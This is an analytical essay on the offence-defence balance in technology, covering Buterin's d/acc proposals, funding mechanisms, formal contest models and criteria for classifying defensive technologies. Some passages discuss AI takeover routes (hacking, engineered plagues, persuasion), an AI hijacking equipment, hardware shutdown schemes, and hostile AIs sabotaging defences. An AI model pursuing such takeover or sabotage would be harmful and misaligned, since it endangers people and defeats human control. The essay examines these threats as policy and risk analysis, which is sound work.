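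Balvi requires the projects it funds to be open source, so that others can inspect and reuse the work. Buterin's model was the 19th-century engineers who defeated cholera with clean water, and he wants protection from airborne disease to become similar public infrastructure. In 2025 he added that proprietary vaccines and medical devices make it harder to win public trust. In some cases, though, publishing the funded work could also help attackers.

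This condition shows that a funder can impose a rule on every grantee and still find people to fund. But it is easier to enforce than a disclosure about offence and defence would be, because anyone can check whether a grantee has published a design. Judging whether the design helps defenders more than attackers requires predicting how it will be used.

### The short-timelines objection

In "d/acc: one year later", published in January 2025, Buterin kept the core of his argument and responded to the criticism he found most compelling. Some people concerned about AI safety accepted that defensive technology would help if the world had fifty years to build it. But they thought AI as capable as people might be three years away, and superintelligence another three years after that. In that case, accelerating good technologies would not be enough, and governments would also have to slow the dangerous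 ones.

Buterin conceded that his first essay offered little on this beyond "vague appeals" not to build risky forms of superintelligence. He remained cautious about regulation, partly because rules can become outdated quickly. For example, SB 1047, a bill proposed in California, would have applied to models that cost over $100 million to train. Soon afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for $6 million, by Buterin's figure. He also thought militaries were the most likely to cause a disaster, and governments usually exempt their militaries from safety rules.

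He preferred legal liability, which doesn't depend on such a threshold. He would start with users, since they decide what an AI system does. Because users may be unable to pay for a catastrophe or impossible to identify, he would also consider liability for the companies that develop the system or offer it as a service. More unusually, he suggested liability for the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over while causing a catastrophe. A laboratory that might have to pay if an AI hijacked its machines would have a strong reason to secure them now. Liability for owners could therefore shorten the adoption lag, but it might also bankrupt a small clinic over an attack it could not realistically have prevented.

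If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. He suggested putting a trusted chip in industrial AI hardware. The hardware would keep running only if it received a signature each week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them independent of any military. The same signatures would work on every device, so the three bodies could not shut down one country's machines and leave another's running. Consumer laptops would be exempt, and the scheme would place little burden on developers until a shutdown.

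He considered both measures temporary. A laptop will probably be able to do in about five years what requires a supercomputer today. The delay would therefore help only if people used it to build defences.

This led Buterin back to quadratic funding, which had become something of a popularity contest and gave little support to background work. Two colluding donors with enough money could also take nearly the whole matching fund. Buterin had designed a variant that caps how much any pair of donors can unlock, so an attacker who controls *k* accounts can extract at most an amount proportional to *k*².

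His more recent proposal, deep funding, changes the judges' task from valuing each project to comparing projects. To show that people are bad at absolute judgements, he cites a study in which they offered about $80 to save birds, whether there were 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 of them. Deep funding instead asks jurors whether project A or project B contributed more to a given result, and by how much. Each juror makes only a small sample of the comparisons. Competing AI models fill in the rest, and the system gives the most weight to models that match the jurors' answers.

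People judging whether technologies favour offence or defence might also find it easier to compare them than to give each an absolute score. But deep funding, as Buterin describes it, measures only how much a project contributed to a success, not any harm it did, so it does not solve the problem he found at Gitcoin.

### Can one domain make up for another?

In his 2024 interview, Buterin said that an attackers' advantage in one domain need not be a disaster, because domains where defence is easier can compensate. He gave the example of cannons, which made castles useless but did not clearly make physical warfare as a whole more favourable to attackers. A commenter on the interview highlights objected that good computer security does nothing to stop an engineered plague. The commenter also thought that physical warfare now hugely favours offence, if one counts nuclear weapons.

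Whether compensation works seems to depend on how an attack is structured. Suppose an attacker has to steal a pathogen's design from a secure computer and then release the pathogen in a city. If each step has a one in ten chance of success, the whole attack has a one in a hundred chance. If better computer security then cuts the chance of theft to one in a hundred, the attack becomes ten times less likely to succeed, even if defences against disease have not improved.

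Suppose an attacker can cause a catastrophe by any of three independent routes, each with a one in ten chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If defenders cut two of the routes to one in a hundred, the total falls to about 12%. Even blocking those two routes completely would leave a 10% chance from the third, and a sensible attacker would concentrate on that route.

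Buterin's account of AI risk looks more like the case with separate routes. He writes that an AI might take over by hacking computers, creating a plague or persuading people to trust it, and he matches each threat with a different kind of defence. If any one of these could succeed alone, strength in two domains would not make up for weakness in the third. So the objection seems mostly right for catastrophic risks, and a funder should ask which domain an application protects and how exposed that domain already is.

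### Do some defences need a central authority?

Buterin opposes central control because he thinks the centre is often a source of danger itself. He notes that governments funded research that may have caused the Covid pandemic, though this is unproven. He also blames the World Health Organization for taking years to acknowledge that the disease was airborne, and thinks that compulsory distancing and vaccination caused a lasting political backlash. He likewise worries that an institution strong enough to stop everyone from building superintelligence could later ban other technologies, and that many groups would try to seize it.

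Yet several of the successes he cites relied on central authority. Governments negotiated the treaty that protects the ozone layer, and he counts nuclear non-proliferation as a success so far. His plan to pause AI hardware needs three international bodies that everyone is willing to obey. Even his programme for biological defence relies on state money, as he said that many neglected measures would require "zero authoritarianism" but perhaps up to $5 billion of government funding.

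Much of Buterin's argument still holds if he objects only to forcing people to use a defence, and not to paying for one. Whether voluntary measures are enough depends on the threat. His 2025 essay includes a story set in 2042 in which widespread air filtering slows the spread of a new virus. The virus then disappears because 60% of people wear masks when an air tester detects it and stay at home when they test positive.

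The interview contains a harder case, a plague that kills 45% of those infected and in which each person infects 18 others. To stop it from growing, people would have to cut transmission by more than 94%. Suppose air filters cut it by four-fifths, so that each person infects 3.6 others. If 60% of people then avoided infection completely and the rest did nothing, each case would still cause about 1.4 more. Only a fast vaccine or much wider cooperation would stop the plague. Buterin's plan includes the vaccine, but many governments would probably resort to compulsion until it arrived.

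Nielsen raises another difficulty, which he calls "recipes for ruin": hypothetical technologies that nobody yet knows how to build, but that would be easy to make once discovered and could destroy civilisation. If any exist, he thinks the only sensible way to govern them is to avoid discovering them. Decentralised defence would not prevent their discovery, so somebody would have to discourage the research. He thinks d/acc is sensible if such recipes don't exist, but only a good start if they do.

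### Statements and programmes since 2024

Buterin's idea has gained a following. In November 2024 the Ethereum conference Devcon held a one-day summit on it, and Buterin appeared with the economists Robin Hanson and Eli Dourado in Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024).

Buterin returned to the case for defence in July 2025 with *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025). *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, includes a version in which a superintelligent AI kills everyone, partly with biological weapons. Buterin argued that this outcome was "far from the slam-dunk" the scenario made it seem. Its forecasters expected cures for cancer and ageing by 2029 even in this pessimistic version, and he thought a world with such medicine would also have far better protection against disease. In his view, the scenario gave the attacker extraordinary powers but left the defenders with roughly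 today's technology.

Kokotajlo replied in *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, an online discussion of the essay. He said he would agree if an AI that shared human aims were competing with the hostile ones, but asked what would happen if there were no such AI. Another participant added that hostile AIs could fail to produce a crucial defence, or produce a poor version of it. Thousands of AI companies might not help either, because they would train their systems with similar methods and data.

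This objection is strong because Buterin doubted in 2023 that a balance between many AIs would last, writing that the strongest system might pull ahead very quickly. His 2025 argument requires defenders to have powerful AI they can trust, so it can't by itself refute the view that they won't have any.

His later statements put more weight on technology that people can check for themselves. Multizone, a news site, reported that in September 2025 he called for openness and verifiability across software, hardware and biological systems. In January 2026, ForkLog reported that he would work on open, secure and verifiable software and hardware to protect privacy. The following month he restated d/acc for AI and Ethereum. 林田's *イーサリアム創設者ブテリン氏、仮想通貨とAIの統合論を公表* reports that he rejected the idea that whoever develops AI first wins, and again argued that direction matters more than speed. His proposals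 included AI models that run on a person's own computer and can check a transaction before the person approves it.

Other people have tried to turn the idea into businesses. In 2024, Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people found start-ups, launched a programme called def/acc. The company's co-founder Matt Clifford, who had co-led the first international AI safety summit, called defensive acceleration one of the most important ideas in the world. Under the terms described that year, participants received living expenses for 12 weeks while they looked for a co-founder and an idea. In return, Entrepreneur First got the option to invest $250,000 in their start-up. It then spent another 12 weeks preparing the start-up to raise money from other investors.

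A programme like this can support a company that sells security software to banks, because the banks will pay for it. It is less suited to a wastewater monitoring network, which protects everyone in a city whether or not they pay, unless a government or charity agrees to pay for it.

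## How can the balance be measured, and how does it shift as both sides invest?

Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, measured the offence-defence balance by dividing the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. They were answering critics such as Levy, who thought the balance was too vague to measure.

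Suppose a country has spent $1 million defending a province, and its neighbour would have to spend $3 million to take it. The ratio of the attacker's cost to the defender's is 3. If a new anti-tank missile raises the neighbour's cost to $5 million, the ratio rises to 5 and the missile favours defence. If cheap drones lower the neighbour's cost to $2 million, the drones favour offence. A high ratio does not make the country safe, since a neighbour with ten times the country's budget can easily afford $3 million.

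### What a cost ratio leaves out

The ratio does not measure how much harm a successful attack does. A new weapon could leave the ratio at 3 while making each successful attack a hundred times more destructive.

It also leaves out skill, because a missile costs the same whether or not its crew can use it. Cogan and Panda, in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, studied Taiwan's drones using four indicators they derived from Glaser and Kaufmann's work, only one of which is cost. They argue that drones can help Taiwan by wearing down an invader and complicating its supply lines. But the drones could shift the balance a lot or hardly at all, depending on whether Taiwan buys them cost-effectively, keeps up production and adapts its military doctrine.

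The ratio also omits the value of the target, which affects whether anyone will pay for an attack. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) includes it in a model of a hacker who repeatedly tries to break into a system. Each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *s*, and a break-in is worth *G*. The hacker gives up if *s* is no higher than 1 − e^(−*c*/*G*). If an attempt costs $1,000, this threshold is about 9.5% for a break-in worth $10,000 and about 1% for one worth $100,000. A defence that holds each attempt to a 5% chance of success would therefore deter attacks on the $10,000 target but not on the $100,000 one.

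The defender in this model anticipates the hacker's response. Ebel and Mitra find that the defender should generally spend substantially more than the optimum in an influential earlier model, because that model had no attacker who responded. The best amount to spend can also jump when the system's initial vulnerability changes slightly.

### Why the ratio depends on how much both sides spend

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that Lynn-Jones's version of the cost ratio implies that if $3 million is just enough to defeat a $1 million defence, $6 million is just enough to defeat a $2 million one. Glaser and Kaufmann avoid this assumption by tying their ratio to what the defender has deployed, so it can differ at each level of spending. But both versions treat an attack as either a certain success or a failure.

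Garfinkel and Dafoe start instead from a contest success function, *F*(*A*, *D*), which gives the success an attacker can expect after investing *A* against a defender who has invested *D*. The investments can be money, soldiers or hours of work, and success can be a matter of degree. Garfinkel and Dafoe then measure the balance in two ways. The first is *D* divided by the smallest *A* that achieves a chosen level of success. This is the inverse of Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio, so a larger number means an easier attack. The second is the attacker's expected success at a fixed ratio of the two investments, for example when they are equal.

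Either measure can change as both sides spend more. An invader can go round a wall that covers half a border, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as effective. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that defence would have been notably easier if both countries had had twice the resources.

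Their model of an invasion has a front with several points where the attacker might strike. The defender doesn't know which ones the attacker will choose, so it spreads its army evenly. The attacker concentrates on a few points, but only so many soldiers can usefully fight at each. Suppose there are ten points with room for 10,000 attackers each, and each defender can stop two attackers. If the armies are equal in size, the model gives these results:

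| Size of each army | Defenders at each point | Attackers who break through |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| 30,000 | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| 40,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 0 |

As armies grow, the attacker benefits at first because it can strike in force at more points while the defenders are still thinly spread. Further growth helps the defender, because the attacker runs out of weak points.

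The cost ratio also changes with the size of the defending army, assuming every soldier costs the same. To get 10,000 soldiers through, the attacker needs 14,000 against 10,000 defenders, a ratio of 1.4. Against 20,000 defenders it needs only 18,000, a ratio of 0.9. Against 40,000 it needs 50,000, a ratio of 1.25, and against 50,000 no army is large enough.

In the model, every point on the front is alike and nobody sends reinforcements. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the basic pattern holds under reasonable changes to their assumptions, and that it also appears in a much more complex model by Stephen Biddle and others, which has several dozen parameters. Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate the pattern with the Normandy landings of 1944, when Allied deception forced Germany to spread its troops across many possible landing sites. This one case fits the model, but they did not test the model against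 a large set of battles.

### The same pattern in software

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to zero-days, which are software flaws that attackers have found but the software's makers and users have not. Attackers and defenders both search for flaws, and a flaw that both find is no longer a zero-day. If the software has *N* flaws, the attackers find *A* of them and the defenders find *D*, the expected number of zero-days is:

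zero-days = *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

If a piece of software has 100 flaws and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability *x*, attackers find 100*x* flaws on average. Defenders miss a share 1 − *x* of these, which leaves 100*x*(1 − *x*) open to attack.

This assumes that everyone installs a patch as soon as the defenders find a flaw. Suppose instead that only half of systems install each patch. The average system is then protected against only half of the flaws that both sides find, so it faces 100*x*(1 − 0.5*x) open flaws.

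| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Open flaws if every system installs each patch | Open flaws if half of systems install each patch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 49.5 |

Suppose both sides get a new search tool. If every system installs each patch, the tool favours offence when it raises *x* from 0.1 to 0.5 and defence when it raises *x* from 0.5 to 0.9. If only half of systems install each patch, better tools never help the defender, because the number of open flaws keeps rising, reaching 50 when both sides find every flaw.

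With 80% adoption, open flaws peak at about 31 when *x* is roughly 0.6 and then fall, but perfect tools would still leave 20, about twice the 9.2 at *x* = 0.1. So the same tool can favour offence or defence, depending on how much both sides already invest and how many systems adopt the patches. How quickly organisations install patches therefore matters as much as how good the tools are.

The number of flaws open to attack also depends on who has the tool. If only the defenders have it, and it raises their chance of finding a flaw to 0.9 while the attackers' stays at 0.1, only one flaw is open to attack under full adoption. If only the attackers have it, 81 flaws are open to attack.

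The example assumes that each side's discoveries are independent. Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, argued that attackers are unlikely to have found the same flaws as defenders, so searching for flaws does little to protect anyone. His argument nearly holds in the example when *x* = 0.1, where the defenders' work closes only one of the attackers' ten flaws. But Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested that highly optimised tools may find the same flaws more often than people do, which would favour defenders. They therefore considered the short-term effect of automation ambiguous.

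The model also assumes that programmers add no new flaws during the search. If they do, defenders can reach the favourable late stage only by finding flaws faster than programmers create them. The number of open flaws is also an imperfect measure of danger. An attacker may need only one, so a fall from 25 to 9 might prevent few break-ins.

### When more spending keeps helping attackers

According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, more investment by both sides helps attackers first and defenders later if four conditions hold. Attackers must be able to find gaps when investment is low. A full defence at any point must stop the attack there, and the defender must eventually be able to afford one at every point. Finally, an attack that fails at every point must fail as a whole.

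They doubt that a warship defending itself with missiles could meet the condition of a full defence at every point. Suppose each interceptor destroys its target 80% of the time, and half of the missiles that get past the interceptors hit the ship. If the attacker fires ten missiles and the ship fires ten interceptors, the expected number of hits is 10 × 0.2 × 0.5, or one. If both sides fire a hundred, the expected number is ten. The ship cannot solve this by filling the sky with interceptors, because they would get in each other's way and might destroy one another. Adding missiles on both sides therefore probably continues to help the attacker.

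Defensive drones might do better against a swarm of attacking drones, because they could hover and coordinate, and each could deal with several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible, but far from certain, that large swarms would eventually favour defence. They left attacks with pathogens for future work.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model has only one round, in which both sides use everything they have. This seriously limits its use for judging new technology, because a single round can't represent the adoption lag of a defence that arrives a year after the attack. They expected that more rounds would not usually change the pattern, but had not explored this in depth.

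They also describe three ways technology can shift a balance. It can create a new form of conflict, as computers did with hacking. It can change what a given investment achieves, as machine guns did for an army of a given size. Or it can let both sides do much more of what they already do. They think scholars have neglected this last effect, which is likely to matter more as software and robots take over more of the work, because copying a program costs very little. A funder considering a cheaper version of an existing tool would therefore have to ask what happens when everyone uses much more of it.

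### Attackers who adapt

Defenders in the software model can win by finding nearly every flaw. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, analyses a contest in which attackers keep adapting to whatever defences they meet. The attacker and the defender each decide how intensively to use AI, and the chance of a break-in is:

*q* = *q*₀*h*(*a*) / [*q*₀*h*(*a*) + (1 − *q*₀)(1 + *δ*(*a*)*ds*)]

These symbols, and others that appear when the defender has several systems to protect, have the following meanings:

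| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *a*, *d* | How intensively the attacker and the defender use AI |
| *q*₀ | The chance of a break-in before either side uses AI |
| *h*(*a*) | How much AI strengthens the attack, starting at 1 and rising with *a* |
| *δ*(*a*) | How effective the defender's AI is, starting at *δ*₀ and falling as *a* rises |
| *s* | How broad a range of signals, or signs of an attack, the defender can use |
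| *α* | How fast AI strengthens the attack when the attacker first starts using it |
| *N* | The number of attack surfaces, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts |
| *ρ* | How far extra surfaces dilute the defender's ability to process signals, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully) |
| *γ* | How far signals from one surface help to detect attacks on others, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully) |

The attacker's AI makes attacks stronger and the defender's AI less effective. The adversarial discount is the share of effectiveness that the defender's AI loses.

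Suppose the chance of a break-in starts at 10%. If the attacker's AI makes *h* equal to 3 and the defender has no AI, the chance rises to 25%. The defender then invests enough to make *δds* equal to 4, which would cut the chance to about 6%. But if the attacker's AI also halves the effectiveness of the defender's AI, *δds* is only 2 and the chance is 10%, the same as before either side invested.

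Bono measures the balance with an "arms race ratio", *R*. It divides the amount by which a little more attacker AI would raise the chance of a break-in by the amount by which a little more defender AI would lower it. Defence has the advantage when *R* is below 1. With *h*′ and *δ*′ standing for the rates at which *h* and *δ* change as *a* rises, the ratio is:

*R* = *h*′(*a*)(1 + *δ*(*a*)*ds*) / [*h*(*a*)*δ*(*a*)*s*] + |*δ*′(*a*)|*d* / *δ*(*a*)

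The first term is the attacker's gain from stronger attacks, and the second is its gain from weakening the defence. If *a* stays the same, both terms grow with *d*. More defensive spending still makes a break-in less likely, but it also gives the attacker more to undermine, so the next unit of defence has less effect relative to the next unit of attack.

In the 100-flaw example with full adoption, the same kind of ratio instead falls as *x* rises. When *x* is 0.1, an extra discovery by the attackers adds 0.9 open flaws on average and an extra discovery by the defenders removes 0.1, so the ratio is 9. It is 1 at *x* = 0.5 and one-ninth at *x* = 0.9. The results differ because the software eventually runs out of flaws, whereas Bono's attackers can always make the defence less effective. The flaw model therefore seems better suited to a tool that repairs a stable program, and Bono's to one that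 must recognise attackers who change their behaviour.

Bono thinks defenders could reduce the discount, but not eliminate it, by using AI to attack their own systems and find the weaknesses first. Attackers can adapt in real time, while defenders have to turn each discovery into a change that doesn't interrupt service or break other software.

### Sharing signals across many systems

His main result concerns a defender with many surfaces to protect. Before either side has invested in AI, the ratio is:

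*R*₀ = *αN*^*ρ* / [*δ*₀*s*(1 + *γ*(*N* − 1))]

Suppose *R*₀ is 0.5 for a single surface, so that defence has the advantage. If the defender has ten surfaces, full dilution (*ρ* = 1) and no sharing of signals between them (*γ* = 0), the ratio rises to 5. With *γ* at 0.1 it is about 2.6, and with *γ* at 0.5 it is about 0.9. With full sharing it returns to 0.5, whatever the number of surfaces. Full sharing would mean, for example, that a suspicious login to a cloud account was as useful for detecting an attack on the company's email as for detecting one on the cloud account itself.

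This result depends heavily on dilution. If *ρ* is 0, adding surfaces does not raise the ratio even without sharing, so there is no disadvantage for sharing to remove. Bono thinks *ρ* is close to 1 when human analysts are the bottleneck and closer to 0 when automated systems do most of the processing. Better automation might therefore make his main result less important.

Bono also assumes that all surfaces are alike, and he takes *γ* as given, with no cost for raising it. When a compromised supplier passes malicious software to its customers, sharing signals helps only against what the attacker does after the initial break-in. His proof that there can be at most one equilibrium in which both sides invest requires that the attacker's AI does not erode the defence too quickly. He derives his results from assumed relationships and does not estimate the quantities from data.

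Bono also argues that companies spend too much on their own protection, because part of the benefit comes from pushing attackers towards someone else. He thinks they spend too little on sharing signals with one another, because most of the benefit goes to other companies. He acknowledges that he has not derived this from a model with many defenders. If he is right, a funder could do more good by paying for a shared warning system than by helping one company strengthen its defences.

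### What a grant reviewer can learn from the models

Suppose an applicant proposes a flaw-finding tool that both attackers and defenders will use. In the 100-flaw example with full adoption, raising *x* from 0.3 to 0.4 increases the number of open flaws from 21 to 24, while raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 reduces them from 24 to 21. A reviewer would need to know the current value of *x* to tell whether the tool favours offence or defence. But nobody can count undiscovered flaws, so any estimate of *x* would be very uncertain. The reviewer therefore cannot use the models to score the application reliably.

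Even a reliable score would leave out how much harm an attack does. Neither Bono's ratio nor Glaser and Kaufmann's counts the damage from a break-in, although Bono's model includes the defender's loss elsewhere. Yet a small shift towards offence in attacks that could kill millions may matter more than a large shift towards defence in petty fraud.

The models are more useful for identifying choices that help at any value of *x*. In the 100-flaw example, giving the tool only to defenders always reduces the number of open flaws, and so does installing patches on more systems. When *x* is 0.9, patching all systems instead of half cuts the number from 49.5 to 9. A reviewer who cannot tell whether the tool favours offence can still ask who will have it first and who will make sure people install the patches.

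## Which criteria can classify a technology, and why do experts disagree?

Without reliable numbers, people classifying a technology have to ask simpler questions about it. The questions below come from several literatures, and most of the writers who raised them were arguing about a particular technology rather than proposing a general test.

### Eight questions about a technology

**Does it make attack cheaper or easier by more than it does defence?** Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio measures the cost part of this. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper about releasing AI models, cheap drones at first gave Ukraine reconnaissance and precise strikes against a larger and better-equipped opponent. Once both sides had drones, that advantage eroded, and cheap attacks began to force defenders to buy expensive countermeasures. If a $1,000 drone uses up a $20,000 interceptor, the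 defender spends more than the attacker even when the interceptor hits. On cost, attack drones seem to favour offence, although Ukraine was using them to defend itself.

**Who can use it first?** *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) gives the example of a missile shield, whose effects depend on whether it arrives before or after several countries have deployed large numbers of long-range missiles. If the shield had come first, countries might have decided that such missiles weren't worth building, but a shield that comes afterwards upsets an existing standoff.

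**How long is the adoption lag?** *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) contrasts the frequently updated Chrome browser with critical infrastructure software, which can stay unpatched for years or even decades. The same flaw-finding tool could therefore favour defence in a browser and offence in a power station. Heavy investment has been found to help defenders eventually, but *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that this finding assumes companies actually invest. If only the attacker invests, the attacker gains.

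One criterion is whether a defence works before anyone knows what the attack will be. This follows from Buterin's wish for a world hardened against pandemics "by default", though he does not offer it as a test. Air filters and vaccines both favour defence, but only filters help in the first weeks of an outbreak. A filter catches particles whether they carry influenza or an unknown virus, while a vaccine usually has to match the pathogen, so work on it can't start until somebody has identified the threat.

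**Does it need coordination or a central authority?** Buterin prefers defences that need neither. Spam filters protect people, but he argues that the need for them has left a few large providers in control of email and made it very hard for anyone else to run an email service.

*Thinking Out Loud*, a forum post on safety technologies, quotes a warning that delaying a dangerous technology may be difficult unless one actor, or a handful of coordinating actors, leads its development.

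**How widely will the capability spread?** *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends spreading a dual-use technology widely if it favours defence, and restricting it if it favours offence and could cause a catastrophe. Wider spread increases a technology's effect, whether defensive or offensive. For example, if each holder of a weapon independently has a one in a thousand chance of misusing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 1% with ten holders and about 63% with a thousand. Drones spread fairly slowly because they need factories, operators and maintenance, whereas anyone can copy a published AI model and nobody can easily recall it.

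**Can people undo the harm or find out who caused it?** Lohn notes that many people regard the effects of cyberattacks so far as small and reversible, although he thinks this may understate the value of long-term spying. A hospital with good backups can restore files that a criminal has locked, but nobody can recall a virus from a population. Buterin is particularly worried about artificial plagues because it may be impossible to tell who released them. Attribution directly affects the balance between offence and defence, because attackers who expect to be caught have more to lose, while reversibility mostly affects how much a successful attack matters.

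**Is there a safer substitute?** This criterion comes from work by Sandbrink and his co-authors on risk-reducing technologies. *Beyond defensive technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies it to landmines. An ordinary mine can protect a border during a war and then kill farmers for decades. A mine that deactivates or biodegrades after a while could provide much of the same protection with less harm. The post also mentions the idea that a cyberattack can be a safer substitute for war, because a state can use one to pressure a rival with less provocation. Whether something counts as a safer substitute depends on what people would otherwise do.

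For weapons, mobility is another useful criterion. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) treats it as a rough guide, because a gun fixed in one place is usually defending that place, but adds that much depends on how people use the weapon. Jervis had already found an exception in Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles, which were used only against approaching enemy planes but still made an Egyptian attack possible.

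Disruption of the status quo is a poor guide to whether a technology favours offence or defence. *Beyond defensive technology* treats it as a separate dimension, because a disruptive invention can help either the side that is ahead or the side that is behind.

### The National Academies' framework

In 2018 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published a more formal set of criteria in a report called *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology*. Synthetic biology is the design and construction of new biological parts or organisms. The framework ranks how much concern each new capability deserves. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) lists its four factors, each of which has several parts. In rough terms, they are:

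- Usability of the technology, or how easily people can put it to use.
- Usability as a weapon, or how well the result would serve an attack.
- Requirements of actors, or what skills and resources an attacker would need.
- Potential for mitigation, or how far defenders could prevent or limit the harm.

The framework covers several of the questions above, particularly cost and skill. But it measures concern about misuse, not the offence-defence balance. Most of it describes the attacker's task, and it considers defenders mainly through mitigation. A method of designing proteins might rank as very concerning because it could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, even if it helped vaccine makers far more. To classify the method as favouring offence or defence, an assessor would also have to estimate how much it helps defenders.

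*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* recommends the framework as a starting point for assessing AI tools in biology. Assessors would first identify organisms of interest, then look for AI tools that could help engineer the dangerous traits on the National Academies' list, and then judge how each tool changes the four factors.

The paper also divides a biological attack into six steps, from forming the intention to releasing the pathogen. It gives each step illustrative ratings for the time, money, knowledge and resources required, and for the safeguards against it. It rates the early steps, which mostly involve ideas and data, as easy, and making and testing the pathogen as hard.

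Help with a hard step changes the overall risk much more than help with an easy one. If an attack succeeds only when every step succeeds, raising the chance of completing an easy step from 90% to 100% makes the attack about 11% more likely to succeed, while raising the chance of completing a hard step from 10% to 20% makes it twice as likely. A tool that answers many questions about biology may therefore matter less than one that removes a single difficulty in the laboratory.

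It is hard to tell how much a tool helps, even in ordinary research. The paper describes a machine-learning method that gave a nearly 29-fold improvement over a traditional one. But the team had spent more than 12 months developing it, and did not find out what additional rounds of the traditional method would have achieved. The approach that did best on the team's first task did worst on a second, very similar one. Without better data, risk assessors have to rely on expert ratings of low, medium or high.

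### Wastewater monitoring as a test case

Wastewater monitoring tests sewage for the genetic material of pathogens. Buterin lists it as a promising area for defence, but he doesn't assess it against separate criteria. The answers in this table come from reasoning about how the technology works, not from trials.

| Criterion | How it applies to wastewater monitoring | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
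| Cost and skill | One sample can cover thousands of people. A warning is worth much more to a health service than to an attacker. | Favours defence |
| Who gains first | Cities and health agencies would normally run the system and see the results first. | Favours defence |
| Adoption lag | A city has to set up the system before the outbreak, and officials have to be ready to act on the results. | May greatly reduce the benefit |
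| Prior knowledge of the attack | A test for one virus will miss others. Reading all the genetic material in a sample can reveal surprises, but it costs more. | Depends on the method |
| Coordination | Sewage companies, laboratories and health agencies have to cooperate. A household can't protect itself this way. | Makes the defence more fragile |
| Spread | More cities taking part means earlier warnings, with little extra help to attackers. | Favours defence |
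| Reversal and attribution | A warning can limit an outbreak but can't undo it. Genetic data may help investigators to trace the source. | Slightly favours defence |
| Safer substitute | Town-wide samples can replace some testing of individuals, with less intrusion. | Favours defence |

Monitoring is defence-favouring on most of the criteria, and on any plausible weighting of them. An attacker might watch published results to see whether anyone had noticed a release, but this advantage seems small compared with the warning everyone else receives.

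Experts disagree about how much good outbreak monitoring would do. Suppose the number of infections doubles every four days, and monitoring detects an outbreak 12 days before hospitals would. Officials could act when there were an eighth as many infections. But if they spent those 12 days waiting for hospital cases to confirm the result, the warning would achieve nothing. A funder might therefore do more good by paying for a response plan than for a more sensitive test.

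An air filter can't detect an outbreak, but it needs no agreement between agencies and works on an unknown airborne virus from the first day. Neither filters nor monitoring is more defensive on every criterion, so a single score can't rank them. Monitoring may be more useful in a city with a well-run health agency, and filters in a city without one.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that people assessing defensive AI have to anticipate new harms as well as the immediate benefit, and the same applies to sewage monitoring. The same equipment could look for illegal drugs in the waste from a single building, which the residents might reasonably regard as an attack on their privacy under Buterin's broad definition. Sampling a whole town would avoid most of this problem and still give a warning, but it would be less useful for finding the source of an outbreak.

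### Why Nielsen's examples divide people

Wastewater monitoring is a relatively easy case. In January 2024 Nielsen gave five examples that he thought were much less clear. He had found that people often denied any ambiguity, with some telling him that a technology was obviously defensive and others that it was obviously offensive. He described them as well informed and thoughtful, so ignorance is probably not the main reason they disagreed. They seem to have been answering somewhat different questions.

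**Second-strike nuclear forces** are weapons that can survive a nuclear attack and hit back. They look offensive because they can devastate another country, but also defensive because their purpose is to deter any use of nuclear weapons. Nielsen thinks the answer may depend on the country's institutions, its military doctrine, its relations with other countries, and how easily it could use the same weapons to strike first. Experts disagree here mainly because of who holds the weapons. Two engineers who agree about everything a missile can do could still classify it differently because only one of them trusts the government that owns it, and more research on the missile would not resolve their disagreement.

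**Missile shields** divide people because of how a rival might react. Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, known as "Star Wars", was meant to protect the United States from Soviet missiles. Critics argued that it would make the United States less afraid of retaliation, and so more able to attack first. It could also have provoked the Soviet Union into acting rashly.

A poor defence can still help an attacker. Suppose a country builds a shield that stops 90% of incoming warheads, and its rival has 1,000. If the rival launches them all, 100 get through and the country is destroyed. But if the country attacks first and destroys 900 warheads on the ground, the rival has only 100 left to retaliate with, and about ten get through. Ten would still be a catastrophe, but a reckless leader might accept the risk. Knowing this, the rival would have a reason to build more missiles or to launch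 them sooner.

The United States never built a shield that could stop a full attack, and *Superintelligence Strategy* cites the programme as evidence of how hard it is to make defence dominant against nuclear weapons. This weakens the case for calling the shield defensive, but the danger remains because a rival has to respond to what it thinks the shield might do.

The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* takes the argument further and denies that a technology has a fixed balance at all. On this view, the balance belongs to a particular pair of rivals with particular aims. The essay imagines three countries, one on a plain, one in the mountains and one on the coast. If the plains country attacks the mountain country, it has to spend three times as much as the defender. If the mountain country attacks, it has to spend only a sixth as much as the defender.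 The essay multiplies the two ratios:

3 × 1/6 = 1/2

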